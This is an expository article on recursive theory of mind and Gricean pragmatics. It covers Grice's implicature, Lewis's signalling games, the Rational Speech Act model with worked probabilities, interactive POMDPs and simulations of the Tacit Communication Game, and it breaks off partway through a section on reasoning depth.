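# Recursive theory of mind and Gricean pragmatics in communicating AI agents

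## What does it mean to model a listener's model of the speaker?

Pragmatics is the study of how people use words in context to convey more than the words literally mean. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and other mental states to agents, and to use these to predict what the agents will do. The two subjects overlap in conversation, where a speaker who wants to get a point across has to predict how the listener will interpret the message, and the listener interprets it partly by asking why the speaker chose those words. This reasoning is recursive because each party reasons about the other's reasoning about them. Philosophers first described it in human conversation, and computer scientists now study it in artificial agents that send each other signals and in programs that converse with people. In this field, a "speaker" is any agent that sends a message, and a "listener"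 is any agent that interprets one.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice used a roadside exchange to show how much a short answer can leave unsaid. A driver standing beside a car that will not move tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and he replies, "There is a garage round the corner." He has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver infers that both are probably true. To do so, she must believe that he took her remark as a request for help, that he knows the neighbourhood, and that he would not have mentioned a garage he thought was shut. He must believe that she wants petrol and that she will credit him with knowledge and good faith. If she suspected a prank, she would learn almost nothing from his reply, even though its literal meaning would be the same.

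### Meaning something by a message

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asked what separates telling people something from getting them to believe it. He began with two senses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, and nobody can sensibly add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the bell's kind of meaning "nonnatural" and traced it back to people's intentions. The term "speaker meaning" now refers to what a speaker intends to get across on a particular occasion, partly by having that intention recognised.

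Grice reached his definition by finding counterexamples to weaker ones. On the simplest, to mean something is just to act with the aim of producing a belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, would then mean by it that B is the murderer. Grice thought this plainly wrong, and added that the speaker must also want the audience to recognise the aim. But this is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist on a charger, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention, but her belief doesn't depend on his intentions because the head is proof by itself. Similarly, a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene, however, would persuade him only if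 he thought that the person showing it was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

Grice ended with three linked intentions. In the modern wording of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a speaker means that p by an utterance if she intends

1. the audience to come to believe that p;
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this;
3. that recognition to be the audience's reason for believing that p.

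The passer-by's reply fits because he wants the driver to believe that she can get petrol nearby and wants her to recognise this intention. He relies on her recognising it to convince her, since she cannot see round the corner and has little other evidence.

The definition has had counterexamples almost from the start. A student who tells the examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 surely means it, but is not trying to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a railway employee who reads out departure times and does not care whether any passenger believes them. Choosing a different intended effect can perhaps solve the examination case. The railway employee is harder to handle, since she may have no intention towards her audience at all. Neither case affects the exchanges that matter most for what follows,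 in which one party wants to change what the other thinks.

### What a speaker implies

The driver's conclusion that the garage is open is an implicature, Grice's term for what an utterance conveys beyond its literal content because the listener assumes a cooperative speaker. In a lecture that he gave at Harvard in 1967 and published in 1975, he explained how listeners work implicatures out. Conversation, Grice argued, is normally a joint effort with some accepted purpose, and participants expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations under four headings:

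- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice saw talk as one kind of rational cooperation, so he did not mean these maxims as etiquette. He pointed out that someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six. Speakers often break the maxims, and when they do so openly, listeners look for an interpretation on which the speaker is still cooperating. Grice's best-known case is a teacher's reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the pupil's command of English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader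 concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

In a simpler example, Ann asks Ben how many of the boys went to the party last night, and Ben says, "Some of the boys went to the party." Ann can reason as follows.

1. Ben has said that some of the boys went. Taken literally, this would be true even if all of them had gone.
2. She has no reason to think that he is being uncooperative, so she presumes that he is telling her as much as her question calls for.
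3. "All of the boys went to the party" would have told her more, at no greater length, and would have been just as relevant.
4. He would therefore be falling short on Quantity, unless saying "all" would have broken a maxim of Quality. Either he believes that "all" is false or he lacks the evidence for it.
5. He was at the party until the end and saw who came, so he does not lack the evidence. He must believe that not all of them went.
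6. He knows that she can work this out and has done nothing to stop her. So he has implicated that not all the boys went.

The central distinction, between what a speaker says and what the audience may infer, is older than Grice. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, finds it in John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1867 that building "not all" into the meaning of "some" confuses the two. One sign that Mill was right is that a speaker can cancel the inference without contradiction, as in "Some of the boys went; in fact, they all did."

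Step 5 depends on what Ann believes about Ben. If she thought that he had left early, she would infer from the same sentence only that he cannot vouch for all of them. In a similar example from Grice, a man helping to plan a holiday is asked where a friend lives. He answers "Somewhere in the South of France", and his companion infers that he does not know the town. So a speaker who wants to convey "not all" needs some idea of whether the listener thinks he is well informed.

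Ben also needs to know what he and Ann can take as given. Grice wrote that a listener relies on the meanings of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, among other things. He added that all of this must be available to both parties, and that both must know or assume that it is. Later writers call this common ground, meaning what speaker and listener both take for granted and assume the other takes for granted. Philosophers also use a stricter notion, common knowledge, in which everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on (Egre and Roy 2012). This raises the question of where real reasoners stop.

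### Decoding and inferring

*Understanding verbal understanding* (Sperber, 1994) argues that decoding is only the first step in understanding what a speaker means. On a more common view, speakers encode thoughts into sounds, listeners decode them, and a shared code is enough for communication, without any of the reasoning described above. A code pairs signals with messages, as Morse code pairs two long beeps with the letter M, and a device can apply it automatically. But no such pairing can determine what people mean by "It's late". Sperber imagines three people waiting at Cambridge station for a train due at 5:25. At 5:21 Peter, who believes the worst of British Railways, says that no doubt it's late again. At 5:24 Mary hears the train coming and tells him, ironically, that he is a real seer and it is indeed late. The train stops at 5:26, and a controller with a stopwatch says sternly, "It's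 late!" All three are talking about the same train and timetable, but a listener who knew only English could not tell that Peter is grumbling, Mary is teasing, and the controller is using "late" so strictly that one minute counts.

In Sperber's account, a listener among friends can usually accept the first interpretation that comes to mind and seems worth saying. Listeners need more elaborate reasoning only when that shortcut fails.

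### A game in which meaning depends on expectations

Grice's account of implicature starts from the conventional meanings of words, which he hoped to explain by what speakers usually mean when they use them. In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how words could get meanings by convention without anyone having agreed on them, since the first such agreement would have required a language. He argued that a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people mainly want their choices to fit together and could make them fit in more than one way. For example, the telephone exchange in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents fell into the habit of letting the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked nearly as well,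 but each person followed the existing one because they expected the other to follow it too.

Lewis treated communication as a coordination problem of this sort, the signalling game. The speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and acts, and the payoffs depend on whether the act suits the state. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* describes Lewis's own example, the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, and can hang one or two lanterns in the belfry. Revere sees the lanterns and must prepare the right defence. Each cell in the table gives the sexton's payoff, then Revere's.

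| | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nothing about a lantern favours either code. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning neither man can do better by changing only his own rule, and only their expectations of each other settle which pair they use. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) also describes a bad equilibrium, in which the sexton hangs the same lantern whatever he sees. Revere's best response would then be to ignore it and choose the safest all-round defence, and once he does, the sexton has no reason to change.

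Lepore and Stone note that nothing in Lewis's simple signalling game decides whether one lantern means "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences". A limitation that matters more for the study of machines is Lewis's assumption that the players are rational and have beliefs about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling in organisms with little or no psychology, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that trial-and-error learning and the imitation of successful neighbours can too. The game does not need two people either. In *Convention for One* (2026), a woman who is often awake at night tips over her medicine bottle to signal to her later self that she has taken her pill. In *David Lewis in the lab* (2018), Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups playing Lewis's game quickly developed conventions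 about what the signals meant. But a working code is weak evidence that either side is thinking about the other's mind.

### Counting the levels

Researchers describe the depth of such thinking by its order, best counted as the number of nested mental states a thinker attributes. The passer-by's own belief about the garage is of order zero because it attributes no mental state to anyone. The driver reasons at first order when she concludes, "He believes the garage is open." The passer-by reasons at second order when he foresees that conclusion: "She will believe that I believe it is open."

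Sperber counts this way and gets surprisingly high orders for ordinary talk. A speaker with the full Gricean intention wants the listener to know that she intends him to believe something, which involves three nested states (knowing, intending and believing). A listener who recognises this also attributes to her the wish that he know it, and so reasons at fourth order. Sperber does not suppose that anyone is conscious of these layers, and Grice likewise said he did not want to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences".

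Other authors count differently. Lewis includes the thinker's own state, so if I expect you to expect thunder, I have a second-order expectation by his count, though I have attributed only one state to you. Two papers on "second-order" reasoning may therefore describe different tasks, so it is safer to count the attributions in the sentence the subject had to understand.

### Three things a speaker can get right or wrong

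Order measures how deep the reasoning goes, but not what it is about. A speaker may model what the listener knows. The passer-by mentions the garage because he supposes that the driver has not heard of it. A speaker may also model how the listener interprets words. For example, "garage" would be a poor choice for a visitor who takes it to mean a place to park. A speaker who represents how the listener will interpret each possible message has a listener model. Finally, a speaker may model what the listener believes about the speaker, for instance that he is a local, that he is honest, or that he wants to help.

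A speaker can be right about how a listener will interpret her words but wrong about what he will then believe about her, as another of Sperber's stories shows. Carol and John are at a party, and their baby-sitter usually leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for her to stay until one, but Carol is bored, and at 11:30 she says to John, "It's late." She expects him to think that they must go home for the baby-sitter's sake. He interprets her words as she expected, but she doesn't realize that he has heard about the new arrangement and now believes she is trying to mislead him. John could not have understood her by assuming that she meant well, because he would then have looked for an innocent interpretation of "late". He had to assume only that she intended to *seem* well-meaning and competent.

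The central subject here is what the listener believes about the speaker. These beliefs affect whether the listener accepts a message and, as in the example of Ben's "some", what the listener takes it to convey. A speaker may also care about them for their own sake. The question has become practical with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Philosophers dispute whether such a system means anything by its replies, but people interpret them much as they interpret each other's. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine may not know the drug's other brand names, and may read "rarely" as "never". They will also form an opinion of the chatbot,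 perhaps that it is careful, or that it is hedging to protect the company that made it.

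## How is the reasoning computed, and where does it stop?

Grice described how a listener gets from what a speaker said to what she meant. In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this idea into a calculation, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which assigns a probability to each possible interpretation. The basic version has three layers. A literal listener updates its beliefs using only what the words mean, a speaker chooses her words by predicting how that listener will respond, and a pragmatic listener infers what she meant from why she would have chosen those words.

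### The equations

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, start with the literal listener, L0:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as which object the speaker has in mind, and *u* is a message. The prior, *P(s)*, is the probability the listener gave to the state before hearing anything. The double brackets stand for literal meaning, and equal 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for every state and then scales the results to add up to 1. L0 therefore rules out the states in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

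The speaker, S1, knows the state and chooses a message with L0 in mind:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The expression in square brackets is the message's utility, which rises with the probability that L0 will arrive at the true state and falls with *C(u)*, the cost of the message, which might reflect its length. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, S1 never sends a message that would make L0 rule out the truth. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly she favours more useful messages. When α is close to zero, she picks almost at random among the true ones, and as it grows she settles on the most useful. Modellers don't assume that speakers always choose the most useful message because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, a perfect maximiser would never call a blue circle "blue" if "circle" would identify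 it, but a real speaker might well do so.

The pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from the message to the state:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

This is Bayes' rule. A state becomes more probable if S1 would often have chosen this message in that state, and less probable if S1 would usually have chosen a different one.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation closely follows Grice. If all states are equally likely beforehand, S1 says only what is true (Quality), prefers messages that are true in fewer states (Quantity), and prefers messages that take less effort to say (Manner). Relevance has no term of its own. The equation also extends to a speaker who is unsure of the facts, by averaging the utility over the states she thinks possible. For instance, if Ben left the party early, "all" has an average utility of minus infinity because he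 cannot rule out that it is false.

### One word, worked through

Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick out one of three objects: a blue sphere, a red sphere or a blue cone. She may say only "blue", "red", "sphere" or "cone". The listener considers the objects equally likely, the words take no effort to say, and α is 1. The exponential and the logarithm therefore cancel, and S1 chooses each word in proportion to the probability that it will lead L0 to the right object.

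"Blue" and "sphere" are each true of two objects, so when L0 hears either word, it gives each of the two objects that word describes a probability of 0.50. "Red" and "cone" are each true of only one object, so L0 gives that object a probability of 1.

A speaker who has the blue cone in mind can say "cone", which would lead L0 to it with probability 1, or "blue", which would do so with probability 0.50. Dividing each by their total, 1.50, gives her probability of saying each word, which is 0.67 for "cone" and 0.33 for "blue". Likewise, for the red sphere she says "red" with probability 0.67 and "sphere" with probability 0.33. For the blue sphere, "blue" and "sphere" are equally good, so she says each half the time.

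| S1 has in mind | "blue" | "red" | "sphere" | "cone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue sphere** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Red sphere** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Blue cone** | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

When L1 hears "blue", he uses the first column. The priors are equal and cancel, so the probability of the blue sphere is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33), or 0.60. He favours the sphere because a speaker who meant the cone would probably have said "cone".

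A more sophisticated speaker, S2, can predict L1 instead of L0. If she has the blue cone in mind, "cone" still succeeds with probability 1, but "blue" now succeeds with probability 0.40, so she says "blue" with probability 0.40 / 1.40, or about 0.29. A listener who models her, L2, hearing "blue", assigns the blue sphere a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.29), or about 0.64.

| Listener | How often he expects "blue" from a speaker with the blue cone in mind | Probability he gives the blue sphere on hearing "blue" |
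|---|---|---|
| L0 | (has no model of the speaker) | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| L3 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.67 |

These labels do not match the orders of theory of mind. The listener L1 attributes to the speaker a belief about what a listener will believe, which is already second-order reasoning, and L2 reasons at the fourth order.

A larger α makes the inference stronger. L1 gives the blue sphere a probability of 0.71 when α is 2 and 0.89 when α is 4. Additional levels of reasoning also matter more. When α is 1, the probability never exceeds two-thirds, but when α is 2, it rises from 0.71 to 0.87 to 0.97 over successive levels and approaches 1.

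Costs and priors can cancel the inference or reverse it. Suppose "cone" is a difficult word, with a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). At α = 1, this halves the weight S1 gives the word, so S1 is as likely to say "blue" as "cone" for the blue cone, and L1's probability for the cone on hearing "blue" returns to 0.50. Or suppose L1's prior makes the cone three times as likely as the blue sphere, but S1 still assumes an L0 with a uniform prior. On hearing "blue", L1 then gives the cone a probability of 0.67. L1 still takes into account that the speaker didn't say "cone", but the prior outweighs this.

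### Ending the regress

The calculation could start only because L0 interprets words without thinking about the speaker. Otherwise there would be an infinite regress. To interpret your message, I need to know why you sent it, which depends on how you expected me to interpret it, which depends on what you thought I would believe about your reasons, and so on. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a blog post on the philosophy behind the model, stops the regress by assuming that people are not infinitely smart. Each nested model is less sophisticated than the one around it, and the innermost agent does no strategic reasoning.

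That innermost agent could instead be a speaker who picks at random among true messages, without considering how anyone will take them. The blog post describes this starting point as in some ways more natural, because Lewis held that a language rests on a convention of saying things only when they are true. In the example it makes no difference, since a listener who hears "blue" and assumes such a speaker gives the blue sphere 0.50, exactly as L0 does. But if the word "sphere" were not available, the speaker would have to say "blue" for the blue sphere and would say it only half the time for the cone. Her listener would then give the blue sphere 0.67, while L0 would still give it 0.50.

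Modellers must also decide how many levels to compute above the starting point, and many simply fix a number. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) limits its listeners to zero, one or two levels. It also caps the levels used for each sentence at one more than the number of attributions in it. "Unemployment is at 2%" contains no attributions, so even the most capable listener uses one level. "Senator X claims unemployment is at 2%" contains one, so it allows two levels. Limiting the levels makes the model easy to compute and yields the testable prediction that people with a lower limit will misread heavily attributed claims. But the limit itself has to come from evidence about how people reason.

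Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium instead of modelling levels of reasoning, as in Lewis's signalling game. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) contrasts this approach with RSA, which derives implicatures through step-by-step probabilistic reasoning. An equilibrium has no bottom layer to justify, but a game may have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of the example, the speaker says "blue" for the blue sphere and "cone" for the cone. In another, she says "sphere" for the blue sphere, "red" for the red one and "blue" for the cone. She still never says anything false and the listener is never wrong, even though "blue" means the cone. Equilibrium alone gives no reason to prefer the code people would actually use, just as it gave no reason to choose one lantern for land.

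Iterated best response keeps the literal starting point but replaces RSA's graded choices with strict ones. *Pragmatic Rationalizability* (Jäger and Ebert, 2019) treats literal meaning as the default interpretation, and speaker and listener then take turns choosing the best response to each other's last strategy. In the example, the speaker's best response to L0 is always to say "cone" for the cone and "red" for the red sphere, and either "blue" or "sphere" for the blue sphere. The listener's best response is to take "blue" to mean the blue sphere with certainty. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. RSA approaches the same result as α grows without limit. However, people are less consistent than this model assumes. In *Optimal Reasoning About Referential Expressions* (Degen and Franke), participants did better at interpreting such messages than at choosing them, although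 the inferences were of corresponding difficulty.

The most practical rule is probably to start from a literal base and reason up a small, fixed number of levels. This gives one answer where equilibrium allows several, and it makes room for the mistakes that strict best response rules out.

### What repeated steps achieve

It seems obvious that each extra round of reasoning should make communication more successful, and several researchers had conjectured as much from simulations. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that it need not. They showed that RSA steps increase a sum of two quantities:

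$$G = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha\,E[V]$$

*E[V]* is the expected utility, the average over meanings and messages of the bracketed term in the speaker's equation. *H* is the conditional entropy of the speaker's messages, which measures how unpredictable her wording is to someone who already knows what she means. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, since selecting exactly the right word takes more care than picking one at random. α therefore sets how much being understood counts relative to saving effort.

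Each speaker step maximizes *G* given the current listener, and each listener step maximizes *G* given the current speaker. *G* therefore never falls, and because it has an upper bound, it must converge. The listener's step cannot reduce expected utility, because the entropy depends only on the speaker. The speaker's step can reduce it if the gain in entropy raises *G* by more than the loss in utility lowers it. In one simulation where every word fitted every object to some degree, expected utility rose with depth when α was 1.2 and fell when α was 0.9.

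Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is a threshold in that kind of setting, where meanings are equally likely, messages have no costs and there are as many messages as meanings. Below the threshold, the optimal speaker chooses words at random and conveys nothing; above it, the optimal speaker uses a separate word for each meaning. The proof does not cover the spheres and cone, where there are four words for three objects and each word is either true or false of an object. But the trade-off explains why the answer there stopped at two-thirds. A speaker with the cone in mind still says "blue" a quarter of the time, though "cone" would always work. *G* is about 0.29 where the reasoning stops, compared with 0.23 for a pair who never misunderstand each other, because that pair's speaker has less freedom in choosing words.

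Zaslavsky and colleagues consider this pull towards randomness a defect. They propose a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about how accurately a message can be sent with a limited number of bits. The variant penalises the information that the words carry about the meaning, rather than every departure from randomness. The two models behave differently when α is low and the speaker can also use a word such as "friend", which is true of everyone in the display. The RSA speaker uses all her words about equally often, which tells the listener very little. The variant's speaker says "friend" every time, which tells him nothing but is recognisable as making little effort. Both models fitted one set of human data about equally well, and each fitted best within a few steps.

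### Conversations over time

RSA covers a single message from a speaker whose only aim is to be understood. Agents that work together also act, observe and exchange further messages, and they usually have goals beyond being understood. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard tool for planning under uncertainty. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these beliefs as it observes more, and chooses actions for their long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the possible states also include what the other agent believes and wants.

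Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, added messages to this framework. In simplified notation, the value of an agent's beliefs *b* is

$$U(b) = \max_{m,\,a}\Big[R(b,m,a) + \gamma \sum_{o,\,m'} P(o,m' \mid b,a)\,U(b')\Big]$$

The agent chooses a message *m* and a physical action *a* together. *R* is the immediate reward it expects, minus any penalty for sending the message. The sum runs over what the agent may observe (*o*) and hear (*m′*) next, and *b′* is its beliefs afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All of a message's value comes from changing what the other agent believes, and so what that agent will do, because a message has no direct effect on the physical world. The same framework can therefore model a speaker who cares what the listener thinks of her, or one who gains by lying.

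Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the framework with two agents facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. Each agent gets 20 points if both open the door with the gold, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. They can also wait and listen for a small penalty, and a growl comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 1.5, so an agent listening alone needs seven in a row to reach a probability of 0.94, which it does at the eighth time step. If the agents also tell each other their current beliefs, and both keep hearing growls from the left, each can open the right-hand door at the fifth step, having heard four growls itself and learned of three more from its partner.

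Each agent models how its partner formed its belief, rather than just adding up reports. When the partner announces a probability of 0.77, that figure already includes a growl that the agent reported earlier. Taking the message as fresh evidence would count that growl twice, so the agent updates only on the new growl. It also uses the model to predict which door its partner is likely to open, which matters when a mismatch carries a 100-point penalty.

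As in RSA, the nesting ends with an agent that takes messages literally. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that this agent should move its beliefs part of the way towards whatever it hears, and acknowledges that the rule is not Bayesian. The agent could learn the size of this move, a parameter, from whether believing messages has benefited it. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) later proposed a Bayesian method for learning at this bottom level.

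### Why nested beliefs are expensive

In the example of the spheres and cone, an extra level of reasoning takes only one more pass through a table with three rows and four columns, because the speaker and listener share all their knowledge except which object she means. The tiger game is harder because each agent hears growls that the other doesn't. After one growl, an agent has to consider four combinations of the tiger's two possible positions and the two beliefs its partner may have formed. After two growls, there are six. Even this is a simple case, because each agent knows its partner's goals and how well its partner hears.

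If an agent also has to allow for different kinds of partner, the work multiplies at every level. With up to *M* models of the other agent and *l* levels of nesting, Gmytrasiewicz puts the number of POMDPs to solve at *M* to the power *l*, so ten models and three levels give a thousand POMDPs. Even a single POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. In practice, programs have to approximate. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz use particle filtering, which tracks a sample of the possible beliefs instead of all of them.

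### Is this how Gricean reasoning works?

Some linguists attribute the step from "some" to "not all" to grammar rather than to the listener's reasoning about the speaker. *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures* (Fox and Katzir, 2020) defends this view, on which a sentence can contain a silent counterpart of "only", so that "some" can mean "only some". Its main evidence comes from sentences such as "You may eat the cake or the ice cream", which normally conveys that you may choose either. A model of repeated reasoning can explain this if the speaker has three messages, "cake", "ice cream" and "cake or ice cream", and picks at random among the true ones. She then says "cake" half the time when only cake is allowed, because two messages are true, and a third of the time when both are allowed, because all three are. The listener therefore takes "cake" to mean that only cake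 is allowed, and likewise for "ice cream", which leaves "cake or ice cream" for the case where both are allowed.

The explanation fails with fruit as a third option, even though people understand the sentence with three desserts as easily as the one with two. The three single-dessert messages still pair off with the three single-dessert permissions. But each of the four remaining messages is true in each of the four remaining cases, so the listener can't tell which message goes with which case. Fox and Katzir add that even the two-dessert result requires the listener to treat the possibilities as equally likely, whatever he actually believes, which is awkward for a theory based on probabilistic reasoning.

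They do accept a more modest role for such models. Grammar could supply two readings of "some", with and without "not all", and the listener could choose between them by reasoning about the speaker. CoLa Reading Group's *some thoughts on fox katzir 2020* (2021) replies that RSA models in psychology typically have this role already, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. This defence seems fair, but it gives up part of Grice's original claim, because the listener no longer derives "not all" from the speaker's reasons and only decides whether the speaker meant it.

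The basic model also cannot interpret irony or exaggeration. If L0 rules out a state for a given message, S1 never uses that message for that state, so L1 can never infer the state from it. A speaker who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour therefore could not convey that the weather is awful. *$(RSA)^2$* (2025) proves the general result and makes the speaker's rhetorical strategy part of the model. Other versions let the listener infer which question the speaker was addressing, such as how she feels about a price rather than what the price was. These changes work, but each adds something that the modeller must specify.

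Critics can fairly complain that the modeller already has too many choices. If "cone" were missing from the list of words in the example, a speaker with the cone in mind would have to say "blue", and L1 would give the blue sphere 0.33 instead of 0.60. Scontras and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed method for listing the alternatives, and that α usually has no direct interpretation. α is also hard to distinguish from depth. An L1 with α at about 1.32 gives exactly the same answer to "blue" as an L2 with α at 1, so we cannot tell from that answer alone how deeply someone is reasoning. Researchers usually respond by running experiments in which participants choose from a fixed list of words, measuring their priors separately, and comparing models by methods that penalise extra parameters. This works for laboratory games, but less well for open conversation, where speakers have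 no fixed list.

RSA also leaves out part of Grice's account of speaker meaning. S1 wants L0 to form a true belief, but L0 never considers her intentions, so she cannot rely on him to recognise them. S2 is the first speaker to address a listener who infers why she spoke. Defenders can reply that RSA formalises Grice's account of implicature, not his definition of speaker meaning.

Finally, hardly anyone seems to do this arithmetic when they talk. Scontras and colleagues answer that RSA is a computational-level theory, which describes the problem a listener faces and what a good solution looks like without claiming that the mind goes through these steps. That answer is reasonable, and Grice said something similar about his own account, but it limits what a good fit can prove. A person or machine that gives the blue sphere 0.60 may have modelled a speaker who was modelling a listener, or may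 have learned from experience that people who mean the cone tend to say so.

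## How many levels of reasoning are worth having?

Extra rounds of RSA reasoning often make communication more successful, but Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that they do not always. Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, simulated speakers and listeners with random vocabularies, in which each word had a one-in-ten chance of being true of any object. Accuracy rose with every round, up to the 50 they tried, but only the first few rounds made much difference. However, they always paired speakers with the listeners they were modelling, so the speakers were never wrong about how deeply their listeners reasoned. Real speakers have to guess this, and an extra level can do harm when they guess wrong.

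### Inventing a code

In the Tacit Communication Game, two players have to invent a code using only movements on a board. Each has a token in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and only the speaker sees the goal tile for each token. The speaker moves first, step by step, and must end on its own tile. The listener then moves, guided only by the speaker's path. Both learn whether the round succeeded, but after a failure the listener does not find out which tile was right. In one experiment, human pairs succeeded in over 95% of rounds when their tokens had the same shape, typically because the speaker went to the listener's tile, paused, and then went to its own.

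*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) simulates agents with different orders of theory of mind playing the game. An order-0 speaker treats the listener like a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons, trying paths and remembering what each one produces. An order-0 listener remembers which tiles turned out right or wrong for each path. An order-1 agent puts itself in the place of an order-0 partner, and an order-2 agent in the place of an order-1 partner. The higher-order agents also track how well each order has predicted their partner, and can fall back on a lower order.

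In one example, the tiles are numbered 1 to 9, row by row, and the speaker must finish on tile 1 and the listener on tile 3. The speaker goes right, up, left, left, passing over 6, 3 and 2 on the way to 1. The listener guesses 6, so the round fails. An order-0 speaker now expects the same path to send the listener to 6 again, so it will reuse that path when the listener's goal is tile 6. But an order-0 listener has learned only that the path does not mean 6, and will go to any other tile. An order-1 listener realises that the speaker saw it go to 6 and will use the path to mean 6 from now on, so the pair can use the path as a signal even though it failed the first time.

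If both agents are order 1, they can misunderstand each other again. The speaker now expects the listener to avoid 6, while the listener expects the speaker to mean 6. The table shows the average number of failed rounds before a pair had succeeded with all 56 possible goals. De Weerd and colleagues ran the game with speakers who preferred the shortest path, and again with speakers who preferred a short path that crossed the listener's tile, as people tend to do.

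| Speaker's order | Listener's order | Failures, shortest path | Failures, path across the listener's tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

Two order-0 agents failed more than 13 times per goal, which is worse than guessing. When speakers preferred the shortest path, the best pair was an order-0 speaker with an order-1 listener, and raising either agent's order made the pair perform worse.

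Second-order reasoning helped only when the speaker's path gave the listener a clue. Crossing the listener's tile did not help an order-0 listener, which doesn't consider why the speaker chose that path. An order-1 listener does, and with an order-0 speaker its failures fell from 49 to 7. An order-2 speaker could eliminate the rest by predicting which paths would be ambiguous. For example, a speaker might go right, up, left, left for either tile 3 or tile 6. But up, right, left, left indicates only tile 3, because a speaker that meant tile 2 would have taken the shorter path up, left. This perfect score depends on both agents preferring the same paths and assuming that they do, which agents that don't know each other can't rely on.

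### Why equal depth can fail

The trouble between two order-1 agents is easier to see in a game without messages. Two agents repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. Each scores five points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each remembers only the other's last choice.

| Agent's order | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
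| 0 | (has no model of its partner) | Switches to B, because its partner chose A |
| 1 | Switch to B, as an order-0 agent would | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A, as an order-1 agent would | Switches to B |

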